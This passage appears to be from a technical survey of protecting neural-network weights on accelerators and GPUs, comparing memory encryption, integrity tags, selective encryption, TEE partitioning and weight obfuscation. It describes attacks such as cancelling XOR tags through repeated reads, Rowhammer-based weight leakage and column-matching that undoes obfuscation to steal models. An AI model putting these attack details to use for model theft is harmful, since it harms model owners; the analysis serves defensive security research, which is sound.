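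On a simulated Eyeriss chip running ResNet18, an image-recognition network, the new search produced schedules 1.32 times as fast as SecureLoop's. Strzeszynski and colleagues also used three simulated accelerators to compare the search with rehashing between every pair of layers. The search shortened running time by 3 to 7 percent on ResNet18 and by 41 to 45 percent on MobileNetV3, a network for phones. ResNet18 gained less because it spends more of its time on arithmetic, and much of the rehashing happens during that time. For one convolution layer, the simulator's running times were within 7.3 percent of a detailed hardware model's, so this is one of the better-validated results.

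The same study found that using only a few large blocks can also leave some encryption engines idle, because it assumes that a single engine must process each block from start to finish. With 32 engines, the block shape that was best for a single engine made one MobileNetV3 layer about three times slower than without protection. Choosing a new shape removed almost all of that slowdown.

### Small blocks under a layer tag

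*SeDA* combines the two approaches. It uses SecureLoop's search to find small blocks that fit the tiles of both layers, then XORs their tags into one tag per layer. For weights, it can keep a single on-chip tag that covers the entire model.

Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, developed this design further. They added tags for whole tiles and replaced the search with a formula. For each dimension of two overlapping tiles, it sets the length of a block to a greatest common divisor (gcd):

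block length = gcd(first tile − overlap, second tile − overlap, overlap)

In the convolution example, neighbouring input tiles are 34 values long and overlap by two, so the block length is gcd(32, 32, 2) = 2. Each input tile consists of 289 blocks of 2 by 2 values. If the accelerator stored an eight-byte tag for each block, it would read 2,312 bytes of tags for 1,156 bytes of data. The layer tag removes that traffic, but the engine must still compute 289 hashes per tile. If tiles overlap by a single value, the formula gives blocks one value wide.

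Both papers simulate the same 13 networks on a server NPU modelled on Google's first TPU and on a phone NPU, and they report the same slowdowns. On the server NPU, MGX was 10.93 percent slower than an unprotected chip when it used a tag for every 64 bytes, and 4.28 percent slower with a tag for every 512 bytes. With layer tags, the slowdown was below 1 percent, which is only three or four percentage points better than MGX with 512-byte blocks.

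The simulations also show that mismatched blocks add traffic. If tags were the only source of MGX's extra traffic, moving from 64-byte to 512-byte blocks should have reduced it from 12.5 to 1.6 percent. On the server NPU, it apparently fell by only 3.59 percentage points, to about 9 percent. Most of that 9 percent is presumably data that the accelerator fetched only to complete a check.

The 2026 paper also gives an energy improvement of 87.6 percent. This seems to refer to the energy that protection adds, which fell from 12.9 percent with MGX to at most 1.6 percent on the phone NPU. If so, total memory energy fell by about 10 percent.

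*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposed Seculor, a scheduler that cuts a tensor along every tile boundary used by the layer that writes it or the layer that reads it. Each layer's tiles then consist of whole pieces, called chunks. Seculor XORs the chunk tags into tile tags and then into a layer tag. Partial sums need no chunks, because the same layer writes and reads them in the same tiles. In one worked example, reading a tile takes 48 values and 2 tags with tile-sized blocks, 24 values and 3 tags with horizontal slices, and 20 values and 2 tags with chunks.

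The simulations used Timeloop and the energy model Accelergy for a chip based on Eyeriss, with 168 processing elements and a 32 KB buffer. The abstract gives an average performance improvement of 50.2 percent, which is the mean of the latency reductions against SecureLoop-style slices: 21.3 percent for AlexNet, 48.6 percent for ResNet18 and 80.8 percent for MobileNetV2. But with a 64 KB buffer, the paper gives total running times only 4.8, 8.9 and 2.2 percent shorter than with slices, so the larger figures probably describe the time that protection adds. When the two changes were tested separately, most of the reduction in traffic came from combining tags into a layer tag, an idea that Seculator introduced in 2022, and the chunks reduced it further.

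### Why the results cannot be ranked

| Design | Simulation | Networks | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seculator | In-house simulator, small NPU | 5 image networks | TNPU | 16% faster |
| Securator | Same, plus hardware proof of concept | Same, plus an image generator and a transformer | TNPU | 20.56% faster |
| SecureLoop | Timeloop, several accelerators | Several | Scheduler that ignores encryption | Up to 33.2% faster |
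| SquareLoop | Own memory model, Eyeriss | ResNet18 | SecureLoop | 1.32 times as fast |
| SquareLoop | Own memory model, 3 accelerators | ResNet18, MobileNetV3 | Rehashing between all layers | 1.03 to 1.82 times as fast |
| SeDA and its successor | SCALE-Sim and Ramulator, 2 NPUs | 13 | No protection | Less than 1% slower |
| Seculor | Timeloop and Accelergy, Eyeriss-like chip | AlexNet, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | SecureLoop-style slices | 50.2% average improvement |

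SeDA's percentage is a slowdown relative to an unprotected chip, while the others are improvements over various protected designs. A chip with a larger improvement could still be slower than another if its improvement was measured against a poorer schedule.

Estimates of GuardNN's slowdown show how much the choice of baseline matters. Hua and colleagues estimated it at about 5 percent, but Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated it at 75 percent. They modeled GuardNN with no tag cache and a tag for every 64 bytes, arguing that 512-byte blocks would force the next layer to read data in an impractical order. A fair ranking would require simulating all the designs on the same chip with the same networks, encryption engines and tag sizes. None of these studies includes a large language model.

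### Reordering, substitution and repeated reads

Because XOR ignores order, a memory trojan can swap two blocks within a layer without changing the layer tag if each block's tag depends only on its ciphertext. *SeDA* describes this as a re-permutation attack and prevents it by including the block's address, version number, layer and position in its tag. Seculator and Securator also include the position, so the attack works only against a simpler scheme than theirs. In counter mode, the swapped blocks would also decrypt to noise.

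Substituting an old block also fails, as it does with separate tags. Without the key, the trojan cannot predict how altering a block will change the tag, so it cannot compensate with a second change elsewhere.

This last argument depends entirely on the key. Suppose the tags had 128 bits and the attacker could compute them. The attacker could prepare an altered version of each of 129 blocks and calculate the 128-bit pattern by which each alteration would change the layer tag. Some group of those 129 patterns must XOR to zero, and simple linear algebra finds it. Altering only the blocks in that group leaves the layer tag unchanged. The security argument for Seculor includes a key in the hash, but the paper's listing of the algorithm omits it, so implementations should include the key.

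Repeated reads are a bigger problem for Seculator and Securator. A layer may read the same weights or inputs several times, and a separate register XORs the tags from all those reads. Shrivastava and Sarangi expect the register to be zero after an even number of reads and to equal the first-read value after an odd number. But a trojan could return the correct block on the first read and the same altered block on the second and third. The altered block's tag enters the register twice and cancels out, so the check passes. The trojan needs no key, and in counter mode it can choose which bits to flip.

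Neither paper describes a defence against this. Adding the tags as integers instead of XORing them would probably prevent it, because two copies of the wrong tag would no longer cancel. Seculor fetches and checks each chunk once to avoid the problem, which is safe as long as the chunk stays on the chip. If the buffer is too small and the accelerator has to fetch the chunk again, the second copy needs its own check. Seculor could use the chunk tags it keeps on the chip for reuse, but they take up buffer space.

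### Faults found after the computation

SecureLoop assumes that the accelerator checks every block before computing on it. A 512-byte block needs very little buffer space while it is being checked. To do the same with a layer tag, the accelerator would have to hold the entire layer, which is usually far too big for the on-chip buffer. Designs with layer tags therefore compute first and check later. Seculor sends decrypted data straight to the arithmetic units and compares the layer tags at the end. If they don't match, it stops and discards the results.

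By then, some of those results have usually left the chip. The first layer of ResNet18 produces about 800,000 values, far more than fit in a 32 KB buffer. The accelerator encrypts them and writes them to off-chip memory, which is harmless as long as nothing outside the chip uses them before the check. In Seculator and Securator, the check on a layer's output is complete only after the next layer has read all of it and has already computed on the data.

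Computing on unchecked data could also leak information. Xuan and colleagues argue that an attacker learns nothing from altering Seculor's memory, because the decrypted values never leave the chip. That holds when the order of memory accesses is fixed, but in an expert-routed language model, the activations determine which weights the chip reads next. An attacker could flip one bit of an encrypted activation and watch the address bus to see whether the accelerator chooses a different expert. Each attempt would eventually fail the layer check, so a limit on failures would restrict how much the attacker could learn. Qi and colleagues also warn of side-channel leaks from computing on unchecked data, and SILK makes weights pass several short checks before the arithmetic units use them.

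A late check also makes recovery harder. If a single 512-byte block fails, the chip can read it again in case the cause was a random error on the bus. A failed layer tag doesn't show which data changed, so the chip has to repeat the whole layer. If it has already overwritten the layer's inputs, it must restart the inference. Securator reboots the system after a failed check. An attacker could keep the accelerator from finishing by altering one bit at a time, although anyone who controls the memory can stop the accelerator in simpler ways.

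SeDA's single tag for all the weights causes the longest delay, because the chip can check it only at the end of an inference. For a language model that reads every weight for each token, the chip could run one check per token, and the server would have to hold back each token until its check passed. An expert-routed model reads only some of its weights for each token, so a single tag for the model would never match, and each expert would need its own tag.

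## Encrypting only part of the weights

A layer tag or a computed version number reduces the extra data that memory protection adds, but the encryption engine still has to process every byte of the model. Selective encryption reduces the engine's work by encrypting only a chosen fraction of the weights and leaving the rest readable in off-chip memory. An attacker can copy the readable weights, so the method's security depends on how useful they are without the encrypted ones.

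SEAL, the 2020 design by Zuo and colleagues, uses this method because its six AES engines are far slower than the memory bus of the simulated GPU. Zuo and colleagues ruled out adding more engines because each one takes up more than one square millimetre of the die and draws hundreds of milliwatts or more. If half the data bypasses the engines, the same hardware can support twice the traffic. This advantage shrinks as engines get faster, and six engines as fast as Gueron's would have kept up with this bus.

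### Which weights SEAL encrypts

Zuo and colleagues designed SEAL mainly for image-recognition networks, which divide their activations into channels. A layer's weights form a table with one row for each input channel and one column for each output channel. SEAL adds up the absolute values in each row and encrypts the rows with the largest sums. Research on pruning had shown that a network can lose its smallest weights and regain its accuracy after retraining, so Zuo and colleagues expected those weights to be of little use to an attacker.

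The table below shows a made-up layer with four input channels and two output channels. In a real network, each entry would be a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3. At a setting of 50 percent, SEAL encrypts rows A and C.

| Input channel | Weight for output 1 | Weight for output 2 | Sum of absolute values | SEAL's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 | Encrypt |
| B | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Leave readable |
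| C | −0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Encrypt |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Leave readable |

Encrypting only the weights would not keep them secret. An attacker who knows a layer's inputs and outputs for enough images can find the weights by solving linear equations. SEAL therefore also encrypts the activations in channels A and C. The chip computes

output 1 = 0.9A + 0.1B − 0.6C + 0.2D

If the attacker can read output 1, they can calculate the terms for B and D and subtract them. They then know the value of 0.9A − 0.6C, but not the two weights or the two activations.

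Zuo and colleagues show that a single equation of this kind does not reveal the hidden weights, and they conclude that the weights are safe. But an attacker who records many images gets many equations containing the same weights, and they did not test whether that is enough to separate the weights. Because the attacker may also know the input and output of the whole network, SEAL fully encrypts the first two convolution layers, the last convolution layer and the final layers.

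SEAL uses counter mode and stores each version number beside its data, in an eight-byte field added to every 128-byte line. An extra memory chip holds these fields, as in error-correcting memory. One read fetches both the data and the version number, so the GPU needs no large cache of version numbers and avoids the separate accesses that added 31 to 35 percent to memory traffic in the simulations. A spare bit in the field shows whether the line is encrypted.

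SEAL's threat model is narrow. Zuo and colleagues considered devices such as self-driving cars, whose owners can open them and attach a probe. They trust the memory chips as well as the compute die, and assume that the attacker only reads the bus. In a footnote, they exclude tampering, arguing that a designer can add a hash tree separately. The model therefore leaves out memory trojans, which sit inside the trusted memory chips and can write as well as read.

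### The security test

Zuo and colleagues tested SEAL on three image-recognition networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They trained the protected model, or victim, on 45,000 images. The attacker had another 5,000, generated 40,000 more from them and used the victim's outputs as labels.

The attacker tried to build a substitute model, a copy trained from whatever weights and outputs the attacker could obtain. The attacker knew the network's structure, copied the unencrypted weights and used random numbers in place of the encrypted ones. Training then changed only those random values.

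| Weights encrypted | Accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|
| None | About 94% |
| 20% | About 80% |
| 40% or more | About 75% |
| All | About 75% |

Even with every weight encrypted, the attacker can learn from the victim's answers, so 75 percent is the baseline for judging selective encryption.

The researchers also used the substitutes to make adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. With all the weights encrypted, about 20 percent of the examples also fooled the victim. The rate was similar with 50 percent of the weights encrypted but rose rapidly below 40 percent, so Zuo and colleagues set SEAL to encrypt 50 percent.

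At some settings, the attacker's examples were less effective than those of an attacker with no weights. Since an attacker can always ignore the leaked weights, this suggests that the simulated attack used them badly. Zuo and colleagues suspect that keeping the small weights fixed disturbed the retraining. The attack also did not use the readable activations, which could have served as training targets for individual layers.

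In simulation, SEAL reduced instructions per cycle by 5 to 7 percent compared with an unprotected GPU, while full encryption reduced them by 30 to 38 percent. Inference took 5 to 7 percent longer with SEAL and 39 to 60 percent longer with full encryption. Most of SEAL's improvement over full encryption came from encrypting less data. Storing version numbers beside the data contributed about 7 percent.

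### What the argument assumes

The security argument depends on three premises:

- A weight's importance depends on its size, so reading the small weights helps an attacker very little.
- The hidden weights are hard to relearn, even for an attacker who has the others.
- The attacker has no similar model to start from and must fill the gaps with random numbers.

*Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) offers some support for hiding only part of a model. The simulated attacker replaced the hidden weights with zeros, random numbers or the average weight, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. Once the owner hid more than 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 network's weights, the attacker's advantage became insignificant, even in the worst of ten runs. So the readable weights do not make a working model by themselves, but this is a much easier test for the defense than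 one in which the attacker retrains the model.

*TT-SEAL* (2026) found, as Zuo and colleagues had, that encrypting about 50 percent of an ordinary ResNet-18 reduced the substitute to the baseline. After tensor-train compression, which stores a large array of weights as a chain of smaller arrays, the substitute still did better than the baseline with more than 90 percent of the compressed weights encrypted. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary network contains redundant weights, so the readable ones often hold less critical information, while a compressed network has less redundancy. The share of weights left readable is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can use. This is a problem for selective encryption because the small devices it is meant for are also the most likely to need compressed models.

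### Attackers who start from a public model

Developers often download a public pretrained model and fine-tune it on private data. An attacker can download the same model. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested how well partial protection works in that case. They studied designs that keep part of a model in a CPU's TEE and run the rest unprotected on a GPU. These designs don't encrypt accelerator memory but, as with partial encryption, the attacker can read only some of the weights.

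Magnitude, one of the tested designs, hides the largest 1 percent of the weights. The attacker started with the public model, replaced its weights with the victim's wherever those were readable, and trained the result on the victim's answers to queries. The number of queries was less than 1 percent of the size of the training set. The baseline attacker had the public model and the same number of queries, but none of the victim's weights.

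The main tests combined three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) with four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and UTKFace, which contains faces). Across these 12 cases, substitutes for models protected by Magnitude were on average 3.91 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 4.28 times for substitutes for unprotected models.

The 1 percent hidden here is far less than SEAL's 50 percent, so this result alone shows little about SEAL. In a second, more relevant experiment, Zhang and colleagues increased the share of large weights in the TEE until the attacker did no better than the baseline. On average, the TEE then had to do 90.6 percent of the model's arithmetic. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which Zuo and colleagues had also tested, the owner had to hide the entire model.

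*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 20 cases by adding ResNet34 and VGG19. The average share that the owner had to hide fell to 82.18 percent, but in nine cases the owner still had to hide everything. The share was below half in only two cases, ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 (20.35 percent) and ResNet34 on UTKFace (5.22 percent). ResNet34 required hiding 94.96 percent on CIFAR-100 and 100 percent on STL10, so a size rule does not reliably protect it either.

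A likely reason for the failure is that fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their public values. Suppose it changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.52. A rule that encrypts large weights would hide this one, but an attacker who guesses 0.50 is nearly right. The private information is the change of 0.02, and small weights contain such changes too.

Readable weights can also reveal information about the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether an image was in the training set, and random guessing would be right half the time. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the attack was right 67.55 percent of the time with Magnitude and 82.75 percent with no protection. Across the 12 cases of the first study, the TEE had to do an average of 56 percent of the arithmetic to reduce the attack's accuracy to chance. Zuo and colleagues did not test SEAL against this attack.

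These studies are direct evidence against choosing weights by size when the attacker has a related public model. They are only indirect evidence about SEAL's 50 percent setting, because selection by size picks individual weights instead of the rows SEAL uses, and because the studies measure the hidden share as a fraction of the arithmetic, not of the weights. SEAL also encrypts several layers completely. Still, applying the attack to SEAL would require only one change to Zuo and colleagues' test, filling the gaps with public weights instead of random numbers.

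### Rebuilding a model from some of its bits

An attacker without a pretrained model can also fill large gaps in the weights. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy et al., 2021) used Rowhammer to read memory instead of corrupting it. Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends on the bits directly above and below it in the neighbouring rows. The attacker can therefore get the victim's weights placed in those rows, watch for flips in a row the attacker owns, and infer the victim's bits.

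The victim networks stored each weight in eight bits. Knowing a weight's top bit halves the range of possible values, and each further bit halves it again. Rakin and colleagues trained the substitute network with a penalty that pulled each weight towards the middle of its remaining range. The attacker knew the victim network's structure and had about 8 percent of the training images, but never saw the victim's outputs.

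For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack recovered the top bits of about 90 percent of the weights, or roughly 11.5 percent of all bits in the model. A substitute model trained using those bits reached 88.65 percent accuracy, compared with 93.16 percent for the victim and 72.68 percent for a substitute trained without leaked bits. Adversarial examples made with the better substitute reduced the victim's accuracy to 2.21 percent, compared with 62.58 percent for those made without leaked bits.

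Results for other networks varied:

| Network and data | No leaked bits | With leaked bits | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 72.59% | 89.42% | 93.11% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 84.67% | 89.96% |
| ResNeXt-50, CIFAR-100 | 32.81% | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 98.67% | 99.57% | 99.05% |

The traffic-sign result shows little about the value of the leaked bits because the attacker hardly needed them. On the other datasets, the leak closed most of the gap between the baseline and the victim. But the attack on ResNet-18 took more than ten days, and a shorter one was much less useful: after 3.9 days, the attacker had far fewer top bits and the substitute reached only 77.0 percent.

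DeepSteal reveals a little about almost every weight, while selective encryption reveals everything about some weights and almost nothing about the others, so DeepSteal's results cannot show how well SEAL's encrypted weights would resist recovery. They do show that incomplete information about the weights can be enough to build a good substitute model, so relearning the rest is not always hard. Rakin and colleagues list full memory encryption as a countermeasure, since the attacker would then read only ciphertext. With selective encryption, the same attack could still read the unencrypted weights.

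The studies by Zuo, Zhang and Rakin and their colleagues all tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but they gave the attacker different resources:

| Study | Attacker's resources | Readable part | Baseline | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 5,000 images, plus 40,000 generated ones | Smallest 60% of weights | About 75% | About 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Public model, few queries | Smallest 99% of weights | 19.88% | 89.92% |
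| Rakin and colleagues | 4,096 images, no queries | Top bits of about 90% of weights | 72.68% | 88.65% |

The baseline in the second row is low mainly because there were few queries. Zuo and colleagues' test used many labelled images, which let even an attacker with no weights reach 75 percent, so leaked weights could add less.

### Language models

The experiments above used image networks, and the evidence for language models is less direct. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) found ways to recover the original weights from TaylorMLP, a method for releasing a language model's weights in disguised form, which its designers had claimed was secure. TaylorMLP does not use selective encryption, but both methods give the attacker a large amount of information derived from the weights and rely on informal arguments that this information is not enough for a successful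 attack.

The pretrained-model attack should also work on language models fine-tuned from a public one, because the attacker would know the starting value of every hidden weight. A model trained from scratch, with no public relative, would be better protected. If such a model had 70 billion weights and its owner encrypted half of them, an attacker would have to relearn 35 billion, which could be expensive. But the attacker would already have the other 35 billion, and the cost of relearning is a poor basis for a security guarantee because better training methods could lower it, whereas breaking AES without the key would require a cryptographic advance.

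### Separating the private weights before training

Zhang and colleagues argue that partial protection fails because owners divide the model after training, when private data have already influenced every weight. Their alternative, TEESlice, divides the model before training. It keeps a public pretrained model unchanged as the backbone and adds small private layers, called slices, beside its layers. The owner trains only the slices on private data.

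Training starts with many slices, each 18 times smaller than the layer it accompanies. The method then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1 percent of the original model's. The TEE runs the remaining slices, while the GPU does most of the backbone's computation. The backbone's weights contain nothing private, since anyone can download them.

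The activations passing between the TEE and the GPU still need protection, because an attacker could use them to work out the slices. The TEE adds a random mask *r* to each activation vector *h*, and the GPU applies a linear layer *g* to the sum. The TEE then removes the mask's effect:

g(h) = g(h + r) − g(r)

It can compute g(r) in advance because the mask does not depend on the input.

In the 20 cases tested by Li and colleagues, attackers' substitutes for TEESlice models were on average 1.32 times as accurate as those in the baseline, where the whole model was hidden. For Magnitude, they were 3.85 times as accurate. TEESlice did not always protect the model as well as hiding all of it. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the attacker's substitute reached 30.87 percent accuracy with TEESlice and 14.62 percent in the baseline. A separate comparison on CIFAR-100, with between 50 and 30,000 queries, found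 no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and the baseline. The slices accounted for 3.44 percent of the arithmetic on average, and the loss of accuracy was negligible.

On a desktop computer with SGX, TEESlice ran the first study's three networks about 18 times as fast as a TEE running the whole model. An unprotected GPU was still 1.4 to 12 times faster than TEESlice, partly because TEESlice spends time moving data between the TEE and the GPU.

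Li and colleagues adapted the method to large language models with LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that adds a pair of thin matrices beside a layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their main experiments with this version used vision transformers, which process images with an architecture similar to a language model's. The private part accounted for about 0.09 percent of the arithmetic. They also tested TEESlice on three text-classification tasks with the language model BART. Substitutes averaged 55.49 percent accuracy, compared with 56.05 percent in the baseline and 81.46 percent without protection.

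An accelerator could divide its memory in the same way, encrypting the slices and all the activations but leaving the backbone readable. This would avoid most of the work of encrypting weights without exposing anything private. It only helps owners who build on a public model, because a model trained privately from scratch has no public part to leave unencrypted.

### Changing the readable weights

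An attacker who can write to memory as well as read it, for example through a memory trojan, can find a particular unencrypted weight by its value and replace it with any other, unless the chip authenticates the weights. If the weights are encrypted in counter mode without authentication tags, the attacker can still flip chosen bits but cannot see the weight being changed.

Leaving only small weights readable does not limit the damage, because the attacker can replace a small weight with a very large one. Rakin and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which changing a few tens of weights, out of millions, made a network useless.

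SEAL's encrypted weights are exposed too. The bit that marks a line as encrypted is stored beside the data in off-chip memory, and Zuo and colleagues describe no check on it. A trojan could apparently clear the bit and replace the encrypted line with plaintext, which would bypass the AES engine. An attacker can also tell from the bits which rows have the largest weights.

Without integrity protection, an attacker could even learn the encrypted weights by tampering with the readable ones. In the example layer, the attacker runs an image, increases one readable weight in the previous layer, and runs the image again. If the activation that this weight multiplies is also readable, the attacker can calculate how much channel A rises. If A rises by 10 and output 1 rises by 9, the hidden weight is 0.9. The nonlinear step between layers complicates the calculation but probably does not prevent it.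 Zuo and colleagues did not consider this attack because they excluded tampering, but it follows from their equations.

Authentication tags would stop these attacks if they covered the readable weights and the marker bits as well as the encrypted data. The chip would then have to hash every byte it reads, including the data that bypasses the AES engines, so SEAL would lose some of its speed advantage.

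TEESlice can check the GPU's work more cheaply with Freivalds' algorithm. For a layer with weight matrix *W*, the TEE chooses a random vector *s* and computes *Ws* in advance. When the GPU returns the product *hW*, the TEE checks that

(hW)s = h(Ws)

This takes far less work than repeating the matrix multiplication, and the two sides will almost certainly differ if someone has altered *W*. The TEE runs the check periodically, so a trojan that changes a weight and restores it between checks could escape detection.

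## Obfuscating weights instead of encrypting them

TEESlice can leave weights readable on the GPU because anyone can download them. Weight obfuscation also combines a small TEE with an untrusted GPU, but for private weights. The model's owner disguises each weight matrix and gives the GPU only the disguised version. The GPU multiplies this version by the layer's input, and the TEE uses the secret details of the disguise to correct the result.

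An engine on a trusted die must decrypt encrypted weights before they can be used in arithmetic, but a GPU can compute on obfuscated weights while they stay disguised. The GPU therefore needs no key and does not have to be trusted. This makes obfuscation suitable for phones, cars and customers' own computers, whose accelerators often cannot encrypt their memory. However, the attacker is usually the device's owner, who can copy the disguised weights and study them for as long as they like. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative for phones, which keeps the model inside Arm's TrustZone TEE and has the TEE and ordinary software alternate in using the NPU.

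The safest disguise would add an independent random number to every weight. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why this is pointless. For an input *x*, a weight matrix *W* and a random matrix *R*, the GPU returns

x(W + R) = xW + xR

and the TEE has to subtract *xR*. Computing *xR* takes as much work as computing *xW*, so the TEE could have run the layer itself. A practical disguise needs a simpler structure that the TEE can undo cheaply, and an attacker can look for the same structure.

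### Permutation and scaling in a 2-by-2 matrix

The obfuscation methods that take the least computation multiply each column of the weight matrix by a secret number (scaling) and shuffle the columns (permutation). The shuffle changes the matrix itself, unlike schemes that move data between addresses to hide its location. In the example below, the input is (1, 2), so the first output of the original matrix is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.

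| Weights | First column | Second column | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | 11 and 4 |
| Scaled by 2 and 5 | (6, 8) | (10, 5) | 22 and 20 |
| Swapped, as the GPU receives them | (10, 5) | (6, 8) | 20 and 22 |

The TEE swaps the GPU's two outputs back, divides 22 by 2 and 20 by 5, and gets the correct 11 and 4. For a 768-by-768 matrix, the TEE does 768 divisions per input, while the GPU does 589,824 multiplications.

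The obfuscation changes every number in the matrix but keeps the ratios between the numbers in each column. For example, doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), and the second number is still 4/3 of the first. Scaling changes a column's length as a vector and permutation changes its position in the matrix, but neither changes its direction.

### Recognising columns by their direction

Wang, Dong and colleagues showed in *Game of Arrows* (2025) that the directions of the weight columns are enough to undo the obfuscation. Like the attacks on partly encrypted weights, theirs starts from the public model that the victim's owner fine-tuned. Fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions. The researchers measured this by cosine distance, which is 0 for two columns with the same direction and 1 for two at right angles. The average distance between a private column and its public original was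 0.0006, while the next closest public column was 0.80 away.

An attacker can therefore match each disguised column to a public one, which reveals the secret order. The attacker can then estimate each scaling factor by comparing the lengths of the matched columns, and correct the remaining errors by training on a set of the victim's answers less than 1 percent of the size of the original training set.

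Wang and colleagues tested the attack, ArrowMatch, on five obfuscation schemes, using 12 combinations of four models and seven datasets. The models were BERT-Base, two sizes of the language model GPT-2 (the larger with 1.5 billion weights) and the image model ViT-Base. The researchers again measured the accuracy of the attacker's substitute model relative to that of a baseline attacker who saw none of the private weights. The substitutes' average accuracy ranged from 1.64 to 1.68 times the baseline's across the five schemes, compared with 1.70 times when the weights had no protection. The attack put at least 99.98 percent of the columns back in the right order.

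Earlier designers usually tested their schemes by training a substitute model directly from the disguised weights. These substitutes reached only 0.62 to 0.68 times the baseline's accuracy, so the schemes looked secure. But the test showed only that a careless attacker would do better without the disguised weights.

One of the five schemes, TSQP, trains the private model to differ from the public one. This barely reduced the attack's success, because changing the weights enough to hide their origin would make the model less accurate.

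### ArrowCloak and its shared mask

The same researchers proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which turns the columns by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each. This vector is itself a random mixture of the matrix's columns. In the example, suppose it is (1, 3), the first original column minus the second. The TEE adds four times this vector to the scaled column (6, 8) and subtracts twice the vector from (10, 5):

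(6, 8) + 4 × (1, 3) = (10, 20)

(10, 5) − 2 × (1, 3) = (8, −1)

For the input (1, 2), the GPU returns 50 and 6. The TEE computes the dot product of the input and the secret vector, which is 7. It then subtracts 4 × 7 from 50 and adds 2 × 7 to 6 to get 22 and 20, which it divides as before. The TEE needs only one such dot product per input, however many columns the matrix has.

ArrowMatch's substitutes averaged 1.10 times the baseline against ArrowCloak. Wang and colleagues measured speed on a desktop computer with SGX and an NVIDIA GTX 1080. The larger GPT-2 took 23.3 seconds to process an input entirely inside SGX and 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak. It took 4.3 seconds with Slalom, an earlier system that sends the GPU masked inputs but undisguised weights. Undoing the disguise took 41 percent of ArrowCloak's running time, while the GPU's arithmetic took 16 percent.

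The paper also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Many modern cryptosystems rely on LWE being hard. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. It needed to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like LWE, which could at most show that anyone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak. Standard LWE also requires a uniformly random matrix and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak both come from the victim's weights.

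Liu and colleagues also attacked the scheme itself, since a faulty proof does not prove that a scheme can be broken. Every disguised column contains some multiple of the same secret vector, so that vector dominates the differences between the columns. An attacker can use standard linear algebra to find the vector's direction from the disguised matrix alone. Once the attacker removes that direction from both the public and the disguised columns, 767 of 768 dimensions remain, and the old similarity is visible again.

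This attack needs no answers from the victim and no training data. It recovered between 99.92 and 100 percent of the column order in six combinations of model and task. For a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the attack took about 12 seconds and produced a copy that gave the same answer as the original for 99.54 percent of the test inputs.

ArrowCloak can be run with more secret vectors. Liu and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 512 on the BERT model. The attack still found 99.98 percent of the column order, but it could no longer separate the weights from the masks, and the copy agreed with the original only 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. But with 512 vectors, the TEE had to do about as much arithmetic for its corrections as it would to run all the protected matrix multiplications itself. With 64 vectors,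 the corrections took an eighth of that arithmetic, but the copy still agreed with the original 95.5 percent of the time.

### LoRO and low-rank masks

A related approach hides the weights under a mask that the TEE can store and compute in compressed form. Xiong, Sun and colleagues developed it in *LoRO* (2025) after exploiting a statistical weakness in earlier schemes with an attack that uses prior knowledge about the weights. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes one weakness of this general kind. A trained network's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size. If a scheme replaces only a few important weights with random values, those values form visible clusters on the curve, and the attacker can retrain just those weights.

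LoRO changes every weight using a low-rank mask, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 768-by-768 weight matrix, two thin matrices with two columns each contain 3,072 numbers, compared with 589,824 in a fully random mask. The TEE multiplies the input by one thin matrix and then by the other, so it needs about 192 times fewer multiplications than with a fully random mask. LoRO also reuses a few stored factors to build the masks of all layers, which reduces the secure memory it needs from gigabytes to tens of megabytes.

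Xiong and colleagues report that the accuracy of stolen models fell to 0.94 times the reference level, presumably that of an attacker without access to the weights. With the best earlier methods, it was at least 3.37 times that level. Inference took 1.49 times as long, compared with 112 times as long when the whole model ran in the TEE.

Zhou and colleagues then found a weakness that LoRO shares with the earlier schemes. A low-rank mask changes the columns in only a few directions. Many designs also replace their masks regularly to limit what an attacker can learn about any one of them, but this gives the attacker several copies of the same weights under different masks. The Collapse attack compares four copies to separate the changing mask from the constant weights.

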